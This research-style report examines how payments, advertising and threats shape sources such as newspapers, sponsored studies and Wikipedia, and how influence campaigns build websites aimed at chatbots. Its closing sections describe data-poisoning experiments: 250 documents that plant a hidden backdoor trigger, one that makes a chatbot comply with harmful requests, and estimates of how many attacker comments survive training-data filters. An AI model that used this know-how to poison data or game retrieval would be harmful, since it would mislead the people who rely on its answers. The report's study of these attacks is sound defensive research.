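Baruch Ivcher, who controlled Channel 2 before the men who signed the contract, later said he had turned down $19 million for a government veto over his news. In 1997 his channel reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The Interior Ministry then stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. The law barred foreigners from owning a television channel, so a judge friendly to the government handed control to the minority shareholders. But this pressure also caused trouble for the government. Protesters held noisy demonstrations in Lima, the US House of Representatives condemned the case, and Fujimori ended up withdrawing Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

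### The channel he left out

Montesinos did not bribe Channel N, a cable channel with tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to the newspaper *El Comercio*, whose owners valued their reputation highly and might have refused a bribe. He also seems to have thought small audiences were harmless. On one tape he scoffs at *El Comercio*'s print run of 80,000 and says he is instead worried about Channel 4, which reached two million people.

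In September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, obtained a tape of Montesinos, the secret-police chief, paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Olivera played it at a press conference. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and the bribed channels then began to broadcast it too. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan from Montesinos. The government collapsed, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan.

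Until then, one free channel had not been enough to ruin the plan, although one is enough in Besley and Prat's model. Channel N had aired an opposition candidate's press conference that every other channel ignored, and Montesinos could still boast that the event "never existed". In September, by contrast, the channel had proof on film, and the larger channels gave up hiding it. McMillan and Zoido guess that their owners did so because enough people had seen or heard about it.

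Peru's case is also unusual. The records exist because the briber filmed himself and then lost power. A payer who kept no records and stayed in office would leave researchers nothing to study, so nobody can tell from Peru how common such arrangements are or how often they fail.

### Advertising and the stories that newspapers run

Governments and companies can legally pay a newspaper by advertising in it. In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) studied Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each paper's front page dealt each day with corruption in the national government then in office. Di Tella and Franceschelli then compared each paper's monthly totals with what the government had spent on advertising in it.

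When a newspaper's monthly government advertising was higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of typical variation, its coverage of government scandals was lower by 0.23 of a front page that month, or 18% of a standard deviation in coverage. There was no such pattern for scandals that did not involve the government.

The size of the estimate depends on what the calculation controls for. When it controls only for differences between newspapers and between months, an extra million pesos of advertising goes with about two fewer front pages of scandal a month. Some of this is political sympathy, since a president may advertise in newspapers that like him and would have treated him gently without the money. The figure falls to 0.87 of a page when the calculation also controls for each newspaper's usual relationship with each president. It falls to 0.53 when that relationship can drift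 over time, and the statistical evidence for this last estimate is weak.

Di Tella and Franceschelli cannot rule out two innocent explanations for the remaining link between government advertising and coverage of corruption. A government may not want its advertisements next to stories about its own corruption, or a scandal may sell more copies and attract private advertisers, who take the space. Individual cases suggest that some officials did cut advertising to punish newspapers. In December 2002 the newspaper *Río Negro* reported on a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén province, and by the paper's account the province began cutting its advertising drastically that month. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the province had violated the paper's right to free speech.

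The method detects when a newspaper covers a scandal less than its rivals do, so it would miss a scandal that all four newspapers had agreed to ignore. More than half of the 101 scandals in the data appeared on the front page of only one newspaper, which suggests that some other scandals may have appeared on none.

Private companies that advertise in newspapers also seem to get less negative coverage. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie and co-authors, 2021) examined how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls are a good test because drivers want to know if their brakes may fail, while the manufacturer would prefer little coverage. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly with them over the previous two years. As in Argentina, advertisers chose where to advertise, so some unmeasured difference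 between newspapers could account for part of the link. The pattern could also come either from manufacturers contacting newspapers or from editors deciding on their own not to annoy them.

### Hungary before and after a quarrel

The best way to avoid these problems is to find a moment when the relationship between payer and newspaper suddenly changed. Hungary had several such changes. Until 2015, most of the media connected to Viktor Orbán's right-wing party belonged to the business group of Lajos Simicska, Orbán's former college roommate. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) compared where state-owned and private firms advertised. If both kinds were only looking for customers, they should have responded to the same changes in readership.

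When Simicska's group bought the free tabloid *Metropol* in 2011, state-owned firms raised its share of their newspaper advertising from 20% to 50% within a month, while private firms continued to spend little there. The paper's readers, who picked it up in subway stations, can hardly have changed that fast. After Orbán's party won the 2010 election, state-owned firms also raised the share of their billboard advertising that went to companies Simicska had bought the year before, from 30% to over 80%. Shared political values can't easily explain this shift, because billboards have no editorial content.

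In February 2015 Simicska and Orbán fell out in public. The share of state-owned firms' newspaper advertising that went to Simicska's two dailies dropped from 60% to 20%, while private firms again left their advertising unchanged. His main political paper, *Magyar Nemzet*, began to write more about corruption. Before the quarrel it had covered scandals slightly less than another right-leaning daily outside his group. Afterwards the share of its articles about scandals was about 70% higher than that paper's.

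In 2016, a business group connected to an ally of Orbán bought the news site Origo. State-owned firms then raised Origo's share of their advertising on the two leading news sites by 49 to 61 percentage points relative to private firms. Compared with the period before an earlier change of editor, the share of Origo's articles that dealt with corruption scandals fell by 1.65 percentage points relative to its main rival.

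These sudden shifts make Hungary stronger evidence than Argentina, but they do not isolate the effect of money. Simicska had just insulted the prime minister in interviews, and may have wanted his newspaper to attack the prime minister even if the advertisements had continued. Szeidl and Szucs also have to assume that changes in political connections did not alter what readers wanted, which they admit is less plausible for the quarrel than for the sale of Origo. In the published version of the paper, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) used a mathematical model to separate the owners' ideology from the exchange of favors, and found that both mattered. The model also implies that government advertising makes newspapers and websites more profitable for friendly investors than for anyone else, which can change who owns them and so influence coverage without any offer to an editor.

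In the 2017 version, Szeidl and Szucs also estimate that each dollar of advertising for a connected outlet cost the government about $1.90, because the advertisements would have done more good elsewhere. At that rate, advertising is a fairly cheap way to deliver a bribe, and it looks legal.

### Defamation law, regulators and violence

Pressure is harder to measure than advertising because it has no price. Stanig (2015), in *Regulation of Speech and Media Coverage of Corruption*, compared local newspapers across Mexican states with different defamation laws and found that corruption received significantly less attention where the law was more repressive. This comparison could mislead, because politicians with a lot to hide may also pass harsher laws. Stanig therefore also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor that affects the law and is assumed to affect coverage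 only through the law. The result depends on that assumption, which nobody can fully test.

Counting lawsuits would not have measured this, because an editor who fears a trial may drop a true story before anyone sues.

PDRI-DevLab's *Press Freedom and Reporting on Corruption* (2025) tracked reporting on government corruption across countries in the 18 months before and after governments tightened their control of the media. Coverage fell consistently after restrictive regulatory changes, such as the appointment of a new head of the media regulator in Cameroon and in Hungary, but not after changes in the law. This need not contradict Stanig, who compared places with different laws rather than the months before and after a new law. A new law may take years to deter reporting, whereas a regulator can pressure editors immediately. But governments often impose several restrictions at once, so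 the appointment may not have caused the decline.

*Strategic allies* (2019), which examined front-page headlines in local Mexican newspapers from 2011 to 2013, found that violent government repression deterred critical coverage. The effect depended on local support for the press from non-governmental organizations, opposition parties and the newspapers' own publishers. A reporter whose publisher will back her is harder to silence than one who works alone, as many people who write for the web do.

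Those who use coercion appear to choose their targets much as Montesinos did. In *Selective Control*, Corduneanu-Huci and Hamilton (2022) collected records of about 9,000 acts of censorship by governments and others, such as criminal gangs, in 196 countries between 2001 and 2015. Outlets with wide audiences were at significantly greater risk of severe action, and audience size mattered more to censors than the number or diversity of outlets. Part of this pattern could reflect which attacks get recorded, since an attack on a famous newspaper is more likely to be noticed than one on a small newsletter. The study's theory also assumes that news does not spread from small audiences to large ones. Censors may well believe this, but Montesinos made the same assumption about Channel N and was wrong.

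### Who pays for the study

Funding is often declared in research, unlike in news, so a sponsored drug trial is usually not source capture in the strict sense. Sponsored trials still show how payment can affect content, even when researchers have professional standards to meet and reviewers to satisfy.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review of 75 papers for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely to report results in favor of the manufacturer's product as studies with other funding. If 50 out of 100 studies with other funding had favorable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

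Sponsored studies were also less likely than other studies to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results, with a ratio of 0.83, although this figure comes from only six papers. A reader who skips the tables and goes straight to the conclusion is therefore at greater risk of being misled, and a language model trained mostly on abstracts and press coverage might be too.

Companies may prefer to fund trials of products that already look promising, or may choose a weak competitor for the comparison. Either would produce favorable results with honest measurements, so the review doesn't show that anyone bribed a scientist. Lundh and colleagues found that the standard checks for flawed methods could not explain the difference, so a reader who applied those checks carefully would still miss it. It is less clear how much sponsorship inflates the apparent benefit of a treatment. Global Family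 Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that 19 of the papers addressed the size of the effect, but their results varied and were reported too differently to be combined.

### A ghostwritten review and its afterlife

Capture is much clearer when a sponsor hides behind someone else's name. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the safety of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's product Roundup. The listed authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans under normal use.

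In 2017, lawsuits by people who blamed Roundup for their cancer made Monsanto's internal emails public. In a 2015 email, company scientist William Heydens suggested saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it and outside experts edit and sign it. He recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review that way. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that Monsanto's part in the review did not amount to authorship and that the review's acknowledgments disclosed it.

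By then the review had been widely cited. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes ranked it among the top 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate by citations in *The Afterlife of a Ghost-Written Paper* (2025), and researchers kept citing it after the emails came out. The journal retracted it in late 2025, more than eight years after the disclosure. The retraction notice gave several reasons, among them that Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write the paper without credit, that its authors may have received undisclosed payment from the company, and that their conclusions about cancer relied on Monsanto's own unpublished studies.

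The retraction does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called it probably carcinogenic in 2015, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has disagreed. A source under outside influence can still be right, but this paper's readers could not know whose opinion they were reading.

The glyphosate case shows more of the path from research to AI training data than the newspaper studies do. Later papers, official reports and encyclopedia articles repeat the conclusion of a much-cited review, and these are the kinds of text that developers collect. But citations cannot show whether any of this changed a chatbot's answers about glyphosate. To find out, someone would have to train one model with the review and everything that repeats it, and a second model without them. The journal can mark its own copy as retracted, but an article that repeated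 the conclusion in 2008 without a footnote carries no such mark, so nothing in its text would signal the problem to a model trained on it.

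## Cases in which people were paid or threatened over sources that AI systems use

The Peruvian bribes and the newspaper statistics concern media that people read directly. Since 2025, reporters and public filings have revealed several attempts to influence sources that chatbots also use, including Wikipedia. One contract lists chatbot answers as a target. Most of these cases involve a threat or a documented or probable offer of money. The source's text changed in only some cases, and hardly anyone checked whether a chatbot's answers changed too.

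### Wikipedia pages polished for clients

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* reported that Portland Communications, a public relations firm, had hired middlemen to edit Wikipedia for its clients. Six former employees involved in some of this work said Qatar had asked Portland to edit the country's page so that readers would not immediately see the criticism. The Bureau analyzed the edits and found that some moved bad press below flattering material about the state, some added qualifications to the bad press, and some obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case that involved Qatari businessmen.

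The alleged edits date from 2016 to 2024. Portland used middlemen because it had already gotten into trouble for editing Wikipedia itself. Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, a digest of press coverage, attributes many of the edits up to 2021 to a company called Web3 Consulting. Another client was AGRA, an African farming initiative that the Gates Foundation backs. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, an advocacy group's account of the Bureau's findings, reports that the consultants removed criticism and independent evaluations from AGRA's page. One person ran a network of 26 accounts, which Wikipedia eventually banned on suspicion of paid editing. Wikipedia reversed the edits after the violations became known.

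Portland did not answer the Bureau. A spokesperson later said that Portland "does not have a relationship" with the firm in question and strictly follows each platform's guidelines. That wording does not rule out a past relationship. Portland's founder, Tim Allan, had left in 2019 and later became communications chief to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. Nobody has suggested that he ordered the edits or knew of them. He resigned from Starmer's office in February 2026. Air Mail described the allegations against Portland as an embarrassment for Starmer.

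The contractor opened accounts and posed as ordinary volunteers. As far as the reports show, no established Wikipedia editor took a bribe. The case still fits the definition of source capture if the source is the Wikipedia article, because readers took the article for independent work while a client was paying for parts of it. Most of the reported edits suppressed information, which is hard to notice on a page that hundreds of people have changed. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, says in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) that small edits seem credible because hardly anyone notices them, and that they are hard to undo once they have spread.

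Wikipedia could reverse the edits, but that would not change a model already trained on the edited pages. The effect on a model probably depends on the kind of edit. Moving a paragraph about dead construction workers to the bottom of a page hides it from a reader who looks only at the top, but the paragraph is still in the training data if the model trains on the whole page. Deleting an unfavorable evaluation removes it from both the page and the training data. To measure this, researchers could train models on copies of Wikipedia from before, during and after the edits and ask each model about Qatar and AGRA.

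### Influencers on commission

*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which Philip Dowdell published in Model Republic in November 2026, offers less direct evidence of payment. Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers on the social network X had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry. Model Republic has ties to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies.

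He relied on the links in their posts, each of which sent the reader through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, with a code for the influencer and the campaign, before opening the promoted article. Many of these links led to pages with "urban_legend" in their web addresses as the source of the click. Urban Legend is a marketing firm that promised creators, in its 2023 terms, a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a donation. One influencer who had posted over a hundred of the links also invited followers to sign up with the firm and become paid influencers.

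Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI, and most of these either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's position on China and AI chips, including the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

Who paid for these campaigns is mostly unknown. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI, a political group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, but that does not show that Nvidia paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment. The links also do not show that money changed anyone's opinion, since an influencer paid to support chip sales to China could have supported them already.

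For AI systems, the promoted articles may matter more than the posts. Some of the articles also look paid for. Trending Politics had filed four of its five pieces in these campaigns as sponsored. Upward News, which sells advertisements written like editorials, ran an unsigned piece praising Nvidia's sales to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours. A crawler that collected such an article might lose the "sponsored" label. Dowdell's evidence is about people and websites, so it doesn't show whether any model learned from the articles.

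### Websites written for chatbots

Israel's contracts are much better documented, because the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires anyone who does political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file the contracts. One registered firm is Clock Tower X, owned by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign until that summer. It works for Havas Media Germany, an advertising company that Israel hired.

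According to Truthout, the first contract was worth $6 million and required at least 80% of the content to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. It also included websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", apparently to change how chatbots describe a subject.

The firm's filing of June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026), is less specific. It lists seven monthly items of $4.5 million each, from April to October, all labeled "Digital Advertising". It gives the purpose as a nationwide campaign against antisemitism and does not mention chatbots. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) found records of another $15 million that Havas had paid the firm by March. The two sums total $46.5 million, the figure the news site Drop Site gives for a contract to influence chatbots. Since the money also had to cover other advertising,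 $46.5 million is an upper limit on what Israel spent on chatbots through this firm, and the actual amount may be far lower.

Clock Tower X built a group of websites, each with its own name and apparent identity. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* counts 11. Allyvia argues that Americans benefit from the alliance with Israel, and Econora covers economic cooperation. A third site published Compassion Pulse's *When Humanitarian Organizations Lose Credibility* (2026), which uses Doctors Without Borders as its case study. The sites carry a legally required notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of Israel.

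In July 2026 Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. These tests show that the content reached two AI systems through retrieval, the third step of the capture chain. They do not show that the content changed the answers, because Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without Allyvia. A better test would be to ask the same question many times, with and without Parscale's sites among the search results.

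The sites also appear in raw material for training. The Guardian found them 294 times in Common Crawl's July index. The crawl has around two billion pages, and if FineWeb's filters kept the sites' pages at the average rate, only about a hundred would remain. That number could still matter for a narrow question that few other pages address, but many other people write about US support for Israel. The disclosure is at the bottom of each page, so software that removes boilerplate may drop it and keep the article.

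### A think tank without staff

A second firm, Piro, registered in June 2026. Its filing, which includes the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), contains a $900,000 work order for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot". The largest items include $400,000 for video production, the biggest single amount, and $190,000 for research, strategy and scripts. The order does not mention chatbots either. The Jerusalem Post reported that Piro added a $100,000 order in July for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry.

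In August Piro began filing reports by the Hanover Institute for Public Policy with the Justice Department. The Guardian counted 124 reports in nine days, totaling more than 560,000 words, and found no physical address, no named staff and no sign that the institute existed as a legal entity. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the reports as AI-written. All but one of the headlines open with a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza.

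The reports cite respectable sources, including the World Bank and Amnesty International, and someone checking them sentence by sentence might find few outright falsehoods. They slant the subject mainly through framing. Human rights groups have concluded that Israel is committing genocide or apartheid, and 20 of the reports note that no court has entered a verdict. The reports mention a 2022 study of antisemitic comments on European media outlets' Facebook pages 454 times, even when the topic is land registration or the death toll in Gaza.

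The evidence that Piro targeted chatbots comes from outside its contracts. Its website offers to write content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Hanover's site contained a file that tells AI systems how to read a site. The Guardian found that this file was the unmodified template of Res, a company that sells visibility in chatbot answers. Res's founder, Hai Tran, had registered as Piro's subcontractor in July for a flat fee of $50,000. The Jerusalem Post points out that the filings do not establish that he worked on Hanover or how much of Piro's money went to it.

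Hanover and Parscale's websites are fabricated sources rather than captured ones. A payer who fabricates a source avoids the refusals and leaks that make capture risky. But the source starts without a reputation, so an AI system that ranked sites by reputation would have little reason to choose it. If the whole $100,000 had gone to the 124 reports, each would have cost about $800. Montesinos paid about six times as much for a full-page article in *El Tío*, a newspaper that already had readers.

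Another supposed research body, the Burke Institute, used real people's names for its authors. OpenAI examined the institute in August 2026, when it banned a cluster of Russian ChatGPT users over an influence campaign. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that 34 of the institute's 36 articles were genuine academic papers under the wrong authors' names. One paper on migration carried the name and photograph of a professor of food science in Melbourne. The institute used her reputation without paying her or getting her to change anything.

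Chatbots differed in how they treated Hanover. Communicate Online's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?* quotes tests by Politico in which ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover in response to neutral questions. When the Jerusalem Post asked chatbots whether Israel's army is the most moral in the world, Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok used no sources. After the first news coverage gave ChatGPT something to cite against Hanover, the Guardian asked it for the institute's new research. ChatGPT linked to four reports and warned about the controversy over the institute's funding.

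Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the firm's job was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counter misinformation about Israel. The Israeli foreign ministry denies running influence operations in the United States and says it takes care to obey American law. Hanover discloses its funding on its site and says it does not call itself independent, although it stated on an earlier version of the page that it had no outside funding.

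Whether the campaign succeeded is also disputed. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, told the Guardian that Parscale was influencing chatbots but not public opinion. Israeli officials complained to the press that they had paid Parscale a lot of money for little result. The work continued anyway, and in September *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) reported on another site, IsraelFact.com, which had at least 119 articles in a month and a plain notice that Israel pays for it.

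### Threats to unmask Wikipedia editors

Most Wikipedia volunteers write under pseudonyms. That made it easier for Portland's contractor to pass as 26 people, but it also protects honest editors from anyone who dislikes what they write. Two American efforts have threatened this protection.

The Forward's *Heritage Foundation plans to ‘identify and target’ Wikipedia editors* described documents that the conservative think tank sent to potential donors around the end of 2024. Heritage said that some editors were "abusing their position" by publishing content it considered antisemitic. It planned to identify them using facial recognition software and a database of hacked usernames and passwords. Its staff would also use fake Wikipedia accounts to trick editors into revealing personal details or clicking on links that would identify them. A former FBI agent would help lead the project.

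The documents were vague about what would happen to editors Heritage identified, and The Forward could not tell whether the project had begun. Heritage did not answer The Forward's questions about which editors it was seeking or how it would target them. Tamzin Hadasa Kelly, an experienced editor, called the plan scary but said the methods were familiar to Wikipedians.

Other groups also complained about Wikipedia. In June 2024 a panel of editors had declared the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, a "generally unreliable" source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and more than 40 Jewish groups joined the League in opposing the decision. Groups that make such complaints are trying to persuade editors to change what the articles contain. Heritage's plan to expose editors' identities would work even if it persuaded none of them, because an editor could stop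 writing about Israel out of fear for her job or safety.

The second effort came from Congress. On August 27, 2025, James Comer and Nancy Mace, two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia (House Oversight Committee, 2025). They asked for names, IP addresses, activity logs and other identifying data on editors whom Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a volunteer panel that settles disputes about editors' conduct, had acted against. The request covered the period since January 2023, and they gave the foundation two weeks to respond.

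Comer and Mace said they were investigating manipulation of Wikipedia by foreign operations and by people at universities that receive public money. They cited an Anti-Defamation League report on anti-Israel bias and an investigation by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, into pro-Kremlin manipulation of Wikipedia and of news outlets that AI developers use to train chatbots. So one reason they wanted the data was concern about hidden influence over sources that AI systems learn from, which is also a subject of this report.

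That reason is serious, and records of who edited what could expose a paid network like Portland's. But the request covered everyone the panel had acted against since 2023, including volunteers who had only broken a rule in a heated argument. An editor who expects her name to reach a congressional committee may avoid writing about Israel or Russia, especially if she has no lawyer. The letter requests records, not changes to articles. Under the definition used here, it is pressure only if its senders meant it to affect content, which the text alone cannot establish. Neither the letter nor Heritage's documents show that any editor changed an article in response.

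### Bets that depended on one source

Two cases from prediction markets, where people bet on real events, are relevant because the bets depended on what a particular source published, much as a chatbot's answer can depend on a single retrieved page. Neither case is directly connected to AI.

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh. Users of the betting site Polymarket had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile did not count as a strike. People who had bet against a strike would benefit if Fabian changed his report to say that only fragments had fallen.

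As Fabian recounted in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026), the first messages looked like polite requests for a correction. He replied that footage showed a massive explosion, which a fragment would not normally cause. Someone then circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree to the change. A journalist at another outlet also asked him to make the change, on behalf of an acquaintance who turned out to have placed bets. The acquaintance offered that journalist a share of the winnings if he persuaded Fabian.

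The threats grew worse over the following weekend. A man calling himself Haim wrote that Fabian was about to cost the bettors $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much "to finish you". He mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings, and also offered Fabian money. Fabian left the report as it was and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. Fabian admitted in a Washington Post interview, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the threats had scared him enough to consider revising the report.

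Polymarket settled bets using a map of the front lines in Ukraine published by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. One bet was on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by November 15, 2025. Polymarket's rules counted the town as captured if any part of a certain intersection was red on the map by the end of that day. Shortly before the bet was due to settle, someone at the institute colored the intersection red, although there was no sign of a Russian advance there. The red was gone by the next morning.

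The Institute for the Study of War called the edit unauthorized and apologized in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), which did not mention bets. The statement dated the edit to the night of November 15 to 16, Washington time. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* put it just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, which was early morning in Washington, so the published times do not agree.

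Users had put $1.3 million into this market, and some long-shot bets stood to gain as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The institute then removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. One source said the institute had fired him, but the institute did not confirm this. The map was changed, but no public evidence shows that a bettor paid the researcher or that he placed a bet himself.

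The institute removed the red from its map within hours, but under Polymarket's rules, a later loss of control did not count once the map had shown a capture. An AI system could have a similar problem if a web crawler copies a page before it is corrected, because the copy would still contain the error.

### How such cases come to light

These cases became public in different ways. Former employees talked to the Bureau after months of persuasion, despite strict non-disclosure agreements. Dowdell traced the influencer campaigns through a tracking address they reused, and American law required Parscale to describe his work. Fabian wrote about the threats against him because he hoped to deter others from threatening journalists. If he had changed "missile" to "fragment" and accepted the money, his readers would have seen a routine correction and probably not questioned it.

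Nobody can estimate from the known cases how often payments or threats succeed, or say whether attempts have become more frequent since chatbots became common. A journalist who gives in to a threat has more reason to keep quiet about it than one who resists, and payers who register with the government are easier to find than those who send cash through a friend.

The few tests of chatbots have a similar weakness. Reporters asked a handful of questions about sites they already suspected, and surprising citations are more newsworthy than ordinary ones. News coverage can also change later results. It seems to have led ChatGPT to warn about Hanover, and a campaign that no reporter had discovered would not have prompted such a warning.

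### Licensing payments

Like Reddit, many news publishers have openly sold AI companies access to their text, but the effect on content is harder to see. As far as is publicly known, the companies do not tell publishers what to write. Under the definition used here, a licensing fee counts as a payment for capture only if it depends on what the publisher says or leaves out. Even without that condition, a fee can make a publisher dependent on a company that its reporters have to cover.

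Publishers and critics disagree about whether the deals are wise. In 2024 Jessica Lessin, the founder of the technology news site The Information, warned in The Atlantic that publishers were repeating the mistake they had made with Facebook by relying on technology companies. A few days later, The Atlantic announced a deal with OpenAI. The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, argued that AI search would become one of the main ways people find articles, and that the deal would give the magazine a voice in how news appears there. Lessin's objection was mostly about business, but dependence on the fees could also affect coverage.

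Reporting on the AI developer itself is most at risk. If a publisher's contract with a developer is up for renewal, an editor might soften a story about a scandal at that developer without being asked, as editors may have done for carmakers that advertised in their newspapers. The risk is smaller for a publisher that sells to several developers, because it depends less on any one of them. A developer might also have little to gain from favorable articles if it mainly wants a large supply of reliable text.

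Researchers could study this much as Szeidl and Szucs studied Hungary. Publishers signed their deals at different times, so researchers could compare how they covered a developer's failures before and after signing with how publishers without a deal covered the same events. They might learn more from how contracts end. If a developer dropped a publisher soon after an embarrassing investigation, as Neuquén province cut its advertising in *Río Negro*, every other publisher with a contract to renew would have reason to take note.

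## Experiments that add planted text to training data and retrieved pages

None of the cases so far shows whether captured writing changes how a model behaves, which is the fourth step of the capture chain. Researchers can test this directly by adding text to a model's training data, or to the pages it looks up, and measuring what changes. Some experiments also test the third step, whether the text reaches the system. In nearly all the experiments, the researchers or their software wrote the planted text, rather than a respected author who was paid to write it.

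### A hidden response from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by an unusual phrase, the *trigger*, and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally unless a prompt contained the trigger, in which case it would produce gibberish.

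They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Adding 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, while 100 didn't work reliably at any. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

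Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would become impractical as corpora grew. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents mattered more, and they found the same for a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. It also held in *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage of training that comes later, where they planted a trigger that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. (Altered ratings are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

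The 250 documents used to plant a triggered response are not an estimate of what it takes to change a chatbot's answers about a company. Honest authors don't use the trigger phrase, so no other text in the corpus trains the model to respond to it differently. By contrast, a claim that a solvent is harmless has to compete with every page where it is described as damaging kidneys. Someone who pays for favourable coverage also wants to reach people who ask ordinary questions, and those people will never type the trigger.

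It is also unclear how long such a trigger would last. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive the tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, took part in the study and says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It thinks the main obstacle for attackers is getting their text into the training data.

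### Getting a comment into the corpus

Graf and colleagues measured that difficulty for comments, which a program could post under articles on thousands of websites. They estimated the inclusion probability in three steps:

1. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments.
2. When they planted comments on such pages, 71.9% of the comments survived the extraction of plain text.
3. Of the pages with surviving comments, 5.5% passed the filters. Rules of thumb about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of them, an English-language filter 40.4% of the rest, and a quality filter 47.1% of what remained.

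Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750.

The researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in downloaded copies of the pages and posted nothing on live websites. Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the planted text did not make a page noticeably more likely to be filtered out. Having a language model reword the comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their survival. The 3.4% figure may be too high, because some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show. In a separate count, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account.

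Earlier research on this kind of attack focused on Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its text. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of crawled pages is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose, since one figure is a share of crawled pages and the other a share of a corpus. It also depends on the attacker commenting on every page that allows it.

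To get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus at this rate, the attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages. Someone who has paid a site's owner would need far fewer, because the owner can publish the text as an article. If articles passed the filters at FineWeb's average rate of about a third, about 750 crawled articles would be enough. This rough calculation applies to planting a trigger, not a belief.

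Automated advertisements are not a way to get text into the corpus. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on Common Crawl's pages. They did not test sponsored articles.

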